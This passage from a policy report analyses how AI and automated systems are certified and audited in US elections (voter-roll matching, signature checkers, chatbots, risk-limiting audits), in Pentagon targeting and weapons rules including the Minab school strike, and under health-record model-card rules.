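| Electronic poll book, used to check voters in | Mostly ordinary software | Voluntary EAC certification, plus any state rules |
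| Voter chatbot | Yes | No dedicated federal standard |

Beyond voting machines, electronic poll books have come furthest toward federal certification. They are tablets or laptops that replace the printed list of voters at a polling place, and the number of states and territories using them rose from 23 in 2008 to 40 in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). The Election Assistance Commission certified the first one in February 2025 and had certified four by August 2026. Its certification programme also covers ballot delivery, election-night reporting and voter registration systems, according to *EAC Announces First Federally Certified Electronic Poll Book* (2025), but signature checkers and chatbots, the two tools most likely to use AI, are not on that list.

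Election offices are adopting AI quickly, though mostly for low-risk work. The Brennan Center (2026) found that adoption had doubled in a year and that officials most often used AI to draft social media posts and create graphics. Others use it to turn manuals into training for poll workers. The Election Assistance Commission's *AI Case Studies* (2026) advises them to always have a person check the result.

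Chatbots are riskier because voters act on the answers. *AI Voter Help Hub Final Report* (Chatfield, 2026) describes a project to put one on a county's website to answer registration questions and reduce calls to the office. Many voters will instead ask a commercial chatbot, which no election office controls. States United's *AI and Elections* warns that an answer for the wrong state or year can cause a voter to miss a deadline. A general accuracy test could easily overlook such an error, since last year's deadline was once the right answer. An auditor would have to ask the chatbot about particular counties and dates, and ask again before every election.

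*An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) proposes compulsory audits for AI that identifies possibly ineligible voters, verifies voters' identities or tells people how to vote. It also recommends bias tests, monitoring of error rates and human review for roll maintenance and signature checks. These targets seem right, but the proposal depends on a definition of AI, and some of the worst errors have come from software that wouldn't count as AI.

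### When matching goes wrong

In January 2019 the Texas secretary of state's office sent counties a list of about 95,000 registered voters who might not be citizens. It had compared the roll with driver's licence records, looking for people who had once shown the licence office a document such as a green card. Many had since become citizens, and a licence can stay valid for years after that. Within days the state told counties that about 25,000 people should not have been on the list, and in April it abandoned the exercise to settle lawsuits. The software used no machine learning and probably matched most people correctly, but the licence records were out of date.

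Texas tried record matching again in 2025, this time using SAVE, a federal database of immigration and citizenship records, and found 2,724 possible non-citizens on a voter roll of more than 18 million. The list was far shorter than the earlier one, but officials in Travis County said that about a quarter of the 97 people flagged there had already given the state proof of citizenship.

Errors like these are hard to avoid when the people sought are rare. Suppose a roll of one million voters includes 100 who are ineligible. A matching program finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Its list has about 1,095 names, and about 1,000 of them (91%) are eligible voters. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the program as 99.9% accurate. An auditor should therefore report the share of flagged people who turn out to be eligible, which requires following up a random sample of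 them.

Researchers have done something close to this in Wisconsin. In *The Racial Burden of Voter List Maintenance Errors* (2021), Huber, Meredith and colleagues studied registrants whom the state suspected of having moved and who had not answered a postcard. At least 4% of them then voted at the address where they were registered, so they presumably had not moved. Minority voters were twice as likely as white voters to be in this position. The true error rate must be higher than 4%, because that figure leaves out people who had not moved but did not vote.

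India's recent revision of its electoral rolls used automated checks on a much larger scale. In West Bengal, software compared voters' details with the 2002 roll and flagged what the Election Commission of India called "logical discrepancies", such as a parent's name that did not match or a gap of less than 15 years between parent and child. In January 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the commission to publish the names of the about 12.5 million people flagged. These checks also followed fixed rules, although Mamata Banerjee, then the state's chief minister, blamed many of the mismatches on AI tools used to digitise the old rolls. The 12.5 million people were asked to explain a discrepancy, and the total does not show how many of them were eligible.

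US federal law gives voters some protection after a match. Under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, a state that thinks a voter has moved generally has to send a notice and wait through two federal general elections before removing a voter who neither replies nor votes. The state must also complete systematic removals at least 90 days before a federal election. These rules limit the damage from a bad match but set no standard for the matching itself. An audit law for voter rolls should cover any automated method of flagging voters, because a rule confined to machine learning would have missed the Texas lists and most of the Indian one.

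### What an audit of a signature checker would test

Some states verify people who vote by post by asking for a witness or an identity number, but many compare the signature on the envelope with one on file, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026). Software can do the first comparison. It typically uses machine learning to score how similar the two signatures are, accepts pairs that score above a threshold and sends the rest to staff.

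Choosing the threshold is a policy decision, although it can look like a technical one. A higher threshold catches more forgeries but also sends more genuine signatures to staff for review. In 2020 Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, set its signature-checking machine to 40 on a scale of 100, below the manufacturer's default of 50. Even then, only about 30% of signatures passed automatically. The Trump campaign and the state Republican party sued, and a judge ruled against them, finding no evidence that the setting had let through a fraudulent ballot.

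For a voter with a genuine signature to lose their vote, three things must usually happen. The software fails to pass the signature, staff reject it, and the voter does not correct the problem in time. Let *f* be the share of genuine signatures that the software does not pass, *h* the share of those that staff reject, and *c* the share of rejected voters who put the matter right. The share of genuine ballots lost is then

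*f* × *h* × (1 − *c*)

Small differences between groups can multiply, as in this invented example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine signatures the software does not pass | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those that staff reject | 2% | 4% |
| Share of rejected voters who correct the problem | 70% | 50% |
| Genuine ballots lost | 0.12% | 0.80% |

Out of 100,000 genuine ballots from each group, group A loses 120 and group B loses 800. Group B does at most twice as badly as group A at any single stage, but it loses ballots at nearly seven times the rate overall. An audit of the software alone would find only the gap at the first stage.

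In a 2022 review of the 2020 general election, Washington's state auditor found that counties had rejected Black voters' ballots at four times the rate of white voters' ballots, but found no evidence of bias in how staff reviewed them. The gap may have other causes, such as a lack of experience with voting by post, which is a good reason to measure each stage separately.

An auditor needs about 2,300 genuine signatures from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-rejection rates of 1% and 2%. These cannot be reliably identified from the election office's records, because when a voter never answers the letter about a rejected signature, the signature might be forged or the voter might be on holiday. The auditor would do better to collect signatures from volunteers, on paper and on the electronic pads that licence offices use, and to commission some forgeries.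 Most states do not record voters' race, so comparisons by age or length of registration may be easier.

To test the human review, the auditor could add known genuine signatures to those that staff check. If staff reject the same signature more often when they know the software doubted it, their review is not independent. For the last stage, the auditor would look at how quickly the office contacts voters, by what means, and how many days voters have to respond.

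A state can also rely less on the software. In November 2026, more than 75,000 Arizona voters skipped the signature check by showing identification when they delivered their postal ballots in person (Hupka, 2026, *Did a new voting option help speed up election results in Arizona?*). Officials disagreed about whether this sped up the count.

Someone could also use signature software long after an election, when voters can no longer correct a mistake. Clark and Kohler (2026) reported one such plan in *FBI looked at using AI to review 2020 ballot signatures*. If a tool wrongly flagged 2% of genuine signatures, a review of 500,000 envelopes with no forgeries would still flag 10,000 as suspicious. Anyone presenting such a number as evidence of fraud should have to publish the tool's false-rejection rate beside it.

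### A fixed version and a changing model

Voting-machine certification applies to an exact configuration. On 13 November 2026 the Election Assistance Commission approved a new Dell monitor for one manufacturer's workstations, because the previous model was no longer on sale. Small changes like this get a short review, while the commission treats a larger change as a new version that must be tested.

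It is hard to certify even ordinary software, such as electronic poll books, as quickly as it changes. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *Electronic Poll Books (EPBs) Evaluated at the EAC* (2026), version 4.2.1 of Poll Pad took three months to certify, from January to April 2026. By 12 May the manufacturer had applied for certification of version 4.3.2.

A signature checker could fit this system if the vendor froze its model, because an election office can hash a model's weights as easily as any other file. Retraining is harder to review than an ordinary software update. When a programmer changes ten lines of code, a reviewer can read them and judge whether the change is minor. Retraining may alter millions of numbers at once, none of which means much on its own, so the reviewer has to repeat the tests to learn how the model's behavior changed. This is probably tolerable for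 signature checkers, since a vendor could retrain once between elections and leave time for a new audit.

Chatbots fit certification much less well. A county that rents one from an AI company may not control when the company replaces the underlying model, and the chatbot's information about deadlines and polling places has to change for every election. The county could insist on keeping the same model, even with its known flaws, and check the chatbot's answers separately whenever the information changes.

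Certificates can also expire. The encryption component in a voting machine needs its own federal security validation, which loses "Active" status after five years. In June 2026 the Election Assistance Commission ruled that only an active validation counts towards certification under the current guidelines, with case-by-case exceptions until January 2027. An AI certificate could also expire after a fixed term, though five years would be far too long.

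### Checking the result instead of the software

Election officials have an unusual alternative to auditing software. If voters mark paper ballots, officials can check the outcome by hand without knowing anything about the program that counted them. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they examine randomly chosen ballots until they either have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have completed a full hand count. The statistician Philip Stark introduced the method in 2008, and Colorado began using it statewide in 2017. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, so with a 5% limit, an audit of a contest with the wrong reported winner would lead to a full hand count at least 95% of the time.

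In the *ballot-polling* version, officials compare their sample only with the reported totals. Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob 55% to 45%. Officials start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.10 for each sampled ballot for Alice and by 0.90 for each one for Bob, and stop sampling when the score reaches 20.

The number 20 comes from the risk limit, since 1/0.05 = 20. If the contest were really a tie, each ballot would be equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the average multiplier would be

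0.5 × 1.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1

A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If Bob actually won, the chance is even smaller.

If the reported result is right, the logarithm of the score grows with each ballot by an average of

0.55 × ln 1.10 + 0.45 × ln 0.90 ≈ 0.0050

The logarithm of the running product grows by an average of 0.0050 per ballot and has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0, so the audit needs roughly 3.0/0.0050 = 600 ballots on average. With a margin of 2 points, the multipliers are 1.02 and 0.98 and the average growth is only 0.00020, so the audit needs about 15,000 ballots. In general, it needs about 6/*m*² ballots, where *m* is the margin as a fraction, so halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots.

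| Reported margin | Ballots needed on average, at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 600 |
| 5 points | About 2,400 |
| 2 points | About 15,000 |

These figures hardly depend on how many people voted. Six hundred ballots could confirm a 10-point win in a state with five million voters, but a 2-point contest in a town with 12,000 would effectively need a full hand count. If the machines record how they read each ballot, officials can compare each paper ballot they check with its own record, and they need to check far fewer. With no discrepancies, about 60 ballots are enough for a 10-point margin and about 310 for a 2-point margin.

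A risk-limiting audit can largely replace trust in the counting software. It will probably catch an error big enough to change the winner, whether the cause is a bug, a hacker or a badly trained model that misreads faint marks. Certification is still useful for accessibility, ballot secrecy and reliability on election day, because a recount can't fix failures in those areas. The audit depends on a complete and secure set of paper ballots, and it gives no assurance about contests that officials didn't audit.

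A post-election ballot audit cannot help voters who never got to cast a ballot that counted. Suppose a candidate wins by 200 votes after a matching program has wrongly removed 600 eligible people from the roll. The audit could still confirm the winner, because it samples only from ballots that officials accepted. It would also miss genuine ballots rejected at the signature check. Officials could have a second team examine a random sample of the envelopes the software passed and those staff rejected. They would have to do so early, because they cannot remove an accepted ballot from the count once it has been separated from its envelope to keep the vote secret, and they can help a wrongly rejected voter only until the deadline for corrections.

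### AI outside the election office

Much of the AI used in elections is outside election offices' systems, so voting-machine laboratories have no opportunity to test it. Examples include the AI-generated advertising from candidates and political groups in the 2026 midterms, fake recordings, and automated social media accounts. Panditharatne and colleagues propose disclosure rules for most manipulated political media. They also propose a ban, in the 60 days before an election, on knowingly spreading deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images) that are likely to suppress votes. US certification does not cover such systems, but the European Union's AI Act covers some of them by classing AI meant to influence how people vote as high-risk.

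An audit could test whether an image generator blocks requests for images of a closed polling place, or whether its output carries a label. Setting a pass mark for persuasion would be much harder, because campaign advertising is meant to persuade voters.

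## Military infrastructure: how the Pentagon is required to assess its own AI

The US Department of Defense mostly tests its own AI against standards it writes, and keeps many of the results secret. Counties, by contrast, can buy voting machines that an outside laboratory has tested against a public standard. Congress has ordered the department to be more systematic, but the order leaves out some dangerous systems, and the department has until January 2028 to finish the first round of assessments.

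### Section 1533

Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the secretary of defence to create a "cross-functional team" under the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The team must write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models and match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how each model was developed, security requirements, time periods for validating models, and compliance with ethical principles.

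None of this sets a numerical threshold, so the team could choose a process standard that only requires each programme to record its error rate.

The Act also makes the team responsible for both evaluating models and enabling their "rapid development or procurement", and these jobs may conflict. The listed members include the officials who buy equipment for each service but not the department's operational test office, which tests weapons independently of the people buying them. The secretary may add that office.

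| Deadline | What the department must do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team | Passed, apparently with no public announcement |
| 1 January 2027 | Name lead organisations for different uses of AI | Not yet due |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework | Not yet due |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess every "major" AI system | Not yet due |

The secretary must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each step. If the department never completes a step, no briefing is required, and the committees have to notice for themselves that the step is incomplete. If the framework arrives on time, the department will have only seven months to assess every major system it owns.

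### Which systems are "major"

An AI system is major if it passes three tests. First, it must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would have a "serious adverse effect". Second, it must have at least 500 users in the department a year. Third, it must support military operations, training and planning, or the department's other functions, which together cover nearly everything the Pentagon does. These invented examples show how the tests work.

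| System | Touches a sensitive information system? | Users a year | Compulsory assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting tool at one command | Yes | 400 | No |
| The same tool after a second command adopts it | Yes | 800 | Yes |
| Chatbot that answers questions about pay from personnel records | Yes | 60,000 | Yes |
| Targeting prototype used only in trials | Yes | 600 | No |

The duty to assess doesn't cover the first targeting tool, though one wrong target could kill more people than any mistake about pay. The team's general guidelines could still cover it. The Act doesn't define a "user" either. If 400 analysts run the tool and 2,000 officers receive its target lists, somebody has to decide whether the officers count. A command could also avoid an assessment by limiting a tool to 499 accounts.

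The first test has a different weakness. It measures security risk, meaning the harm that would follow if someone compromised the information system. A targeting tool can also do terrible harm without a breach, while working exactly as its makers intended.

Section 1533 also doesn't require an assessment until after a system is deployed. The definition excludes systems still in development or testing, and a new system cannot have 500 annual users until people are using it. The team must create a process for approving uses of AI, which might serve as a check before deployment. A better rule would cover any system that recommends targets, however few people use it, and would apply before its first operational use.

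### Autonomous weapons

Weapons come under an older rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may help to find and rank them. The directive, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires realistic testing of both kinds against adversaries who adapt, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work.

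Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before operational use. The department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Before approving operational use, they must confirm that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that someone will monitor changes in its data and surroundings. If a later version's algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what they approved, they must review it again. This requirement is a fairly good answer to the problem of stale audits, although its effect depends heavily on what counts as a substantial difference.

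Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a crewed ship. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirements. Since December 2025, the secretary has had to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, identifying the weapon and giving the reason and expected duration (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*).

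The directive calls for programmes to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning strikes on people or things that commanders did not intend to hit, to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, but it sets no numerical threshold. By the rule of three, 30 live firings without an unintended engagement would show only that the rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 such firings, which is too expensive if each missile costs more than a million dollars. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation, which cannot test situations that the simulator's designers never thought of.

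Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The two statements are compatible because the directive is a procedure for approving weapons, and Human Rights Watch objects to some of the weapons it could approve.

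President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a new version, so there is no public account of what would change. Meanwhile, it has continued planning to use more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the department wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027.

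Much of the debate over the update concerns what counts as a weapon. The 400-user targeting tool is not major under section 1533, and the directive doesn't apply to it either if the Pentagon classes it as software rather than as part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security, a legal forum, published a more modest proposal to tighten the existing definitions without rewriting the directive. Changing the definition seems the simplest way to close the gap, because the tests and reviews already exist.

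### Contractors' security and faster approval

Section 1513 of the 2026 Act covers the companies that build or host the Pentagon's AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) shows that the department must write security rules covering theft of a model's weights, tampering, disloyal employees and *data poisoning* (corrupting the data a model learns from). The most capable systems get the strictest rules. The secretary must weigh these protections against how much they would slow AI development, and was required to send Congress a progress report by mid-June 2026.

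The Act directs the department to build on its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification where it can. Under that scheme, accredited private assessors inspect some contractors' security, so the Pentagon already accepts outside audits of its suppliers. These audits cover only security, so a contractor could fully protect a model from theft and still deliver one that cannot distinguish tanks from tractors.

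For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposes an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" to bring models onto the department's shared AI platforms more quickly. One approval for many offices could save a lot of duplicate work, since 20 offices don't need to repeat the same security check. But approving a model for drafting letters doesn't show that it is fit to choose targets. The bill would partly address this by requiring new policies, including rules on testing, auditability and rapid revalidation, for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, which would include the 400-user tool.

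The House proposal would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents. It includes protected disclosures, but Brown, a lawyer at Wiley Rein, says the other details are vague.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further on weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft would turn the directive's review process into law, set testing criteria, and require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Without those records, auditors may be unable to reconstruct why a system suggested a target. The draft would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported on 8 December that House leaders had released a 4,110-page final bill but that the two chambers still seemed to be taking different approaches. None of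 these proposals was law by then.

### Adoption "without delay"

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending on single vendors, and warns that competitors are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight.

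If delay leaves intelligence analysts with a model a year older than the one the public can buy, they may miss things the newer one would find. An assessment that takes six months is of little use if the developer replaces the model after four. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the memorandum, which orders both faster buying and updated rules for autonomous weapons.

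Critics doubt that the safeguards are effective. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The Center for American Progress argues in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* that Congress should write protections into law. A future president can rewrite a memorandum, and by its own terms this one creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

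The memorandum does require testing. By 3 October 2026 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to submit standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the defence term for checking that a system works as specified and suits its mission. New purchasing procedures for the "rapid onboarding" of advanced models were due the same day. White House officials review the testing methods before publication, and agencies need to publish them only "where appropriate". The memorandum does not make deployment wait until the tests are complete, but "removing guardrails" is a little strong as a description because testing is still required.

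Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help auditors, because a vendor could no longer quietly replace the version they had examined. But it also means that a developer who discovered a dangerous fault could not withdraw the model on its own. The government would have to decide to stop using it, possibly during a war. An agency that signs such a contract should also agree on how quickly it will act on a warning from the vendor.

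The clause followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, although the memorandum names no company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a private supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. In early 2026 the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

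Anthropic argued in that dispute that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a claim an independent tester could have investigated. Testing could not have settled who should have the final say, but a credible result might have narrowed the argument. Without one, each side had to rely on its own judgement of the technology. The memorandum now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. These exceptions can cover testing, so the government could keep examining a model it had otherwise stopped buying.

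### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The headline goes further than the evidence Erfan summarises, a Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed a combination of flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

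The AI was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence about possible targets for commanders. A Chinese summary of American press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives the most useful account of what went wrong. Years earlier, American intelligence had listed the site as military. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

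Palantir's spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Trump blamed Iran for the strike, according to Erfan, and by late September the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility. It is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed an old entry that people had made. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

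Official findings might settle some of this. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a CNN report carried in The Jerusalem Post. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them in late November.

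A pre-deployment audit that only tested how Maven's models behave probably would not have prevented the strike. If testers had used accurate records, the models might have handled every one correctly. The reported faults were a record that was years out of date and a mistaken belief about who was checking it.

An audit of the whole targeting process would have had a better chance. Suppose a target database has 10,000 entries and 1% of them are wrong because the site has changed use. By the rule of three, an auditor who compares 300 random entries with recent images has about a 95% chance of finding at least one such error, but the chance that the sample includes one particular school is 3%. The audit would very probably show that the database was unreliable, but the error about the school would probably go unnoticed unless someone then checked the other 9,700 entries.

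The auditor could also plant 20 records of sites known to have changed use and track them. If staff were waiting for the software to raise an alarm and the software had no such function, all 20 would go through unflagged. This test is inexpensive and doesn't require access to a model's internals. It would have exposed the misunderstanding that officials described, as long as the staff didn't know about the test.

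Such an audit could have found the evidence at Minab at almost any time after 2018. In other cases a site will change after the audit, so someone has to repeat the check. The Pentagon could require a recent image of a fixed site before anyone approves a strike on it, and have auditors confirm that staff follow the rule.

Neither of the Pentagon's main rules would have forced this kind of audit in time. Maven recommends targets for people to approve, so the senior review for autonomous weapons does not apply. It probably has enough users to be a major system under section 1533, but the department has until January 2028 to assess it. Even then, the required framework deals mostly with models, and the list does not explicitly require anyone to check whether the intelligence going into a model is current. The team may add that requirement, and it should.

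Human approval is not a sufficient safeguard either. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. A person who approves a target after looking at the same outdated record as the software adds very little protection. The Senate draft includes the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) trace to Senator Mark Kelly in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The phrase would make it clearer whom to blame, but it would not give that person better information.

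### Independence when the evidence is secret

An auditor of Maven would need a security clearance, and the department under audit would normally control access to the evidence. Other AI laws are unlikely to help, since the European Union's AI Act excludes military systems and the proposed FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity. The realistic candidates for auditor are inside the government or work with its permission.

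| Possible auditor | Answers to | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | The secretary of defence, with reports to Congress | Expertise in testing weapons under realistic conditions | Shrinking resources; oversees only some programmes |
| Pentagon inspector general | The secretary and Congress | Can investigate throughout the department | The secretary can block some sensitive inquiries, but Congress must be told |
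| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | Cleared staff outside the department | Cannot compel the Pentagon to follow its recommendations |
| Congressional committees | Voters | Can issue subpoenas and withhold money | Few technical staff |
| Cleared outside assessors | Whoever hires them | Specialist knowledge of AI | The Pentagon can control their contract, access and right to publish |

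Congress created the operational test office in 1983 because the services had an interest in good results for weapons they wanted to buy. Its director needs Senate confirmation and reports to the secretary, separately from the officials who run weapons programmes, so the office is independent of the vendor and the buyer but not of the department. A major programme generally cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests to Congress.

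The office is also getting smaller. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 staff, about half the previous number. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft, meanwhile, would give it the job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries, which it is unlikely to do well with half the staff and a third of the money. Congress has protected some related work through a provision summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It stops the secretary from eliminating certain teams that attack systems during operational tests, unless he first gives Congress a certification.

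The inspector general and the GAO are better suited to checking whether the department follows its own rules. They could ask whether officials held each required review, whether a waiver was justified, or whether a command kept its user count just below 500. The president can dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025. The GAO is less exposed to that pressure because it works for Congress, but it would need more AI specialists to run difficult tests itself.

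Outside assessors with security clearances could supply the technical skill. Section 1533 lets the department rely on assessments by other federal agencies and does not mention private assessments, though the team could add them. The group that advises on autonomous-weapon reviews admits only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. If Congress wanted outside assessors, it could have the GAO choose and pay them, so that a programme office could not drop an assessor after an unwelcome result. It could also give assessors the right to take disagreements, along with classified evidence, to the defence committees.

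Secrecy restricts what an audit can publish more than what it can test. Notices to Congress about weapon waivers must be unclassified but can have a classified annex, and an audit report could use the same arrangement. The public part might give the system's version, the number and type of tests, who conducted them and whether the system passed. The annex would hold details an enemy could exploit, such as which kinds of camouflage fooled the system.

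The Pentagon could also publish a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the full classified report on the day the auditors sign it. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents. If the report were released 20 years later, anyone could use the hash to check that nobody had changed it.

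## Health records: disclosure rules, a failed sepsis predictor and patient data

Since the start of 2025, vendors of American health-record software have had to tell hospitals how they built and tested the predictive tools in their software. That duty ends on 28 December 2026. Election offices have never had a similar right to information about signature-checking software, and the Pentagon is still writing its documentation rules. Disclosure is a weaker requirement than an audit, because nobody has to check what the vendor writes. The history of a widely used sepsis-warning tool shows why someone should check vendors' claims.

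### How record software gets its certificate

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for health record software. An accredited laboratory checks that a product has the functions on ONC's list, such as exporting a patient's record in a standard format. A private body that ONC has authorised then issues the certificate. SLI Compliance, one firm in this business, has also tested voting machines.

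The certification programme is voluntary, but few vendors can opt out because hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use software certified under the programme.

The HTI-1 rule brought AI into the programme. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule Overview and Key Dates* (2024), vendors had until 31 December 2024 to meet a new criterion for "decision support interventions", meaning software that helps staff make decisions about patients. For predictive tools, vendors had to provide 31 facts called *source attributes*, which together make up what the industry calls a model card. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health-technology association HIMSS, explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software. The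 card for the ward tool in the earlier examples might have included these invented entries.

| What the vendor had to describe | Example |
|---|---|
| Developer and funding | Built and paid for by the vendor |
| Intended use, and uses to avoid | Adults on general wards; not children or intensive care |
| Training data | 300,000 stays at four city hospitals |
| Accuracy in the vendor's tests | Missed 20% of cases |
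| Accuracy on patients from elsewhere | Not available |
| Fairness | Missed 19% of cases in men and 22% in women |
| Upkeep | The vendor reviews the model once a year |

A rural hospital could learn a lot from this card, above all that nobody had tested the tool on patients like its own. But HTI-1 was a process standard that required vendors to fill in the card and to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools, without setting a maximum error rate. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) points out that vendors had to fill in the card only when they supplied the tool as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a predictor from another company might get no card.

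### What HTI-5 removes

ONC released a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, apart from three instructions that follow on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the AI duties that will go:

- providing and displaying the source attributes of predictive tools
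- managing the risks of those tools
- regularly reviewing and updating the source attributes and risk practices

ONC also dropped 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, including the one for decision support. It had first planned to drop 34. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as significantly scaled back, but it still removes model cards as planned.

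Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports ONC's reasons as being that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* says ONC also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI when it proposed the change. ONC expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers every change in the rule and doesn't show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade body, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

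A large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the real readers are the hospital staff who choose tools, buy them and monitor their safety. This seems right, because a purchasing committee has time to read about training data and a doctor on a night shift doesn't. Evidence that doctors ignore the cards therefore doesn't show that committees do too. ONC had contributed to the confusion about who the cards are for by presenting HTI-1 as a way to inform "clinical users".

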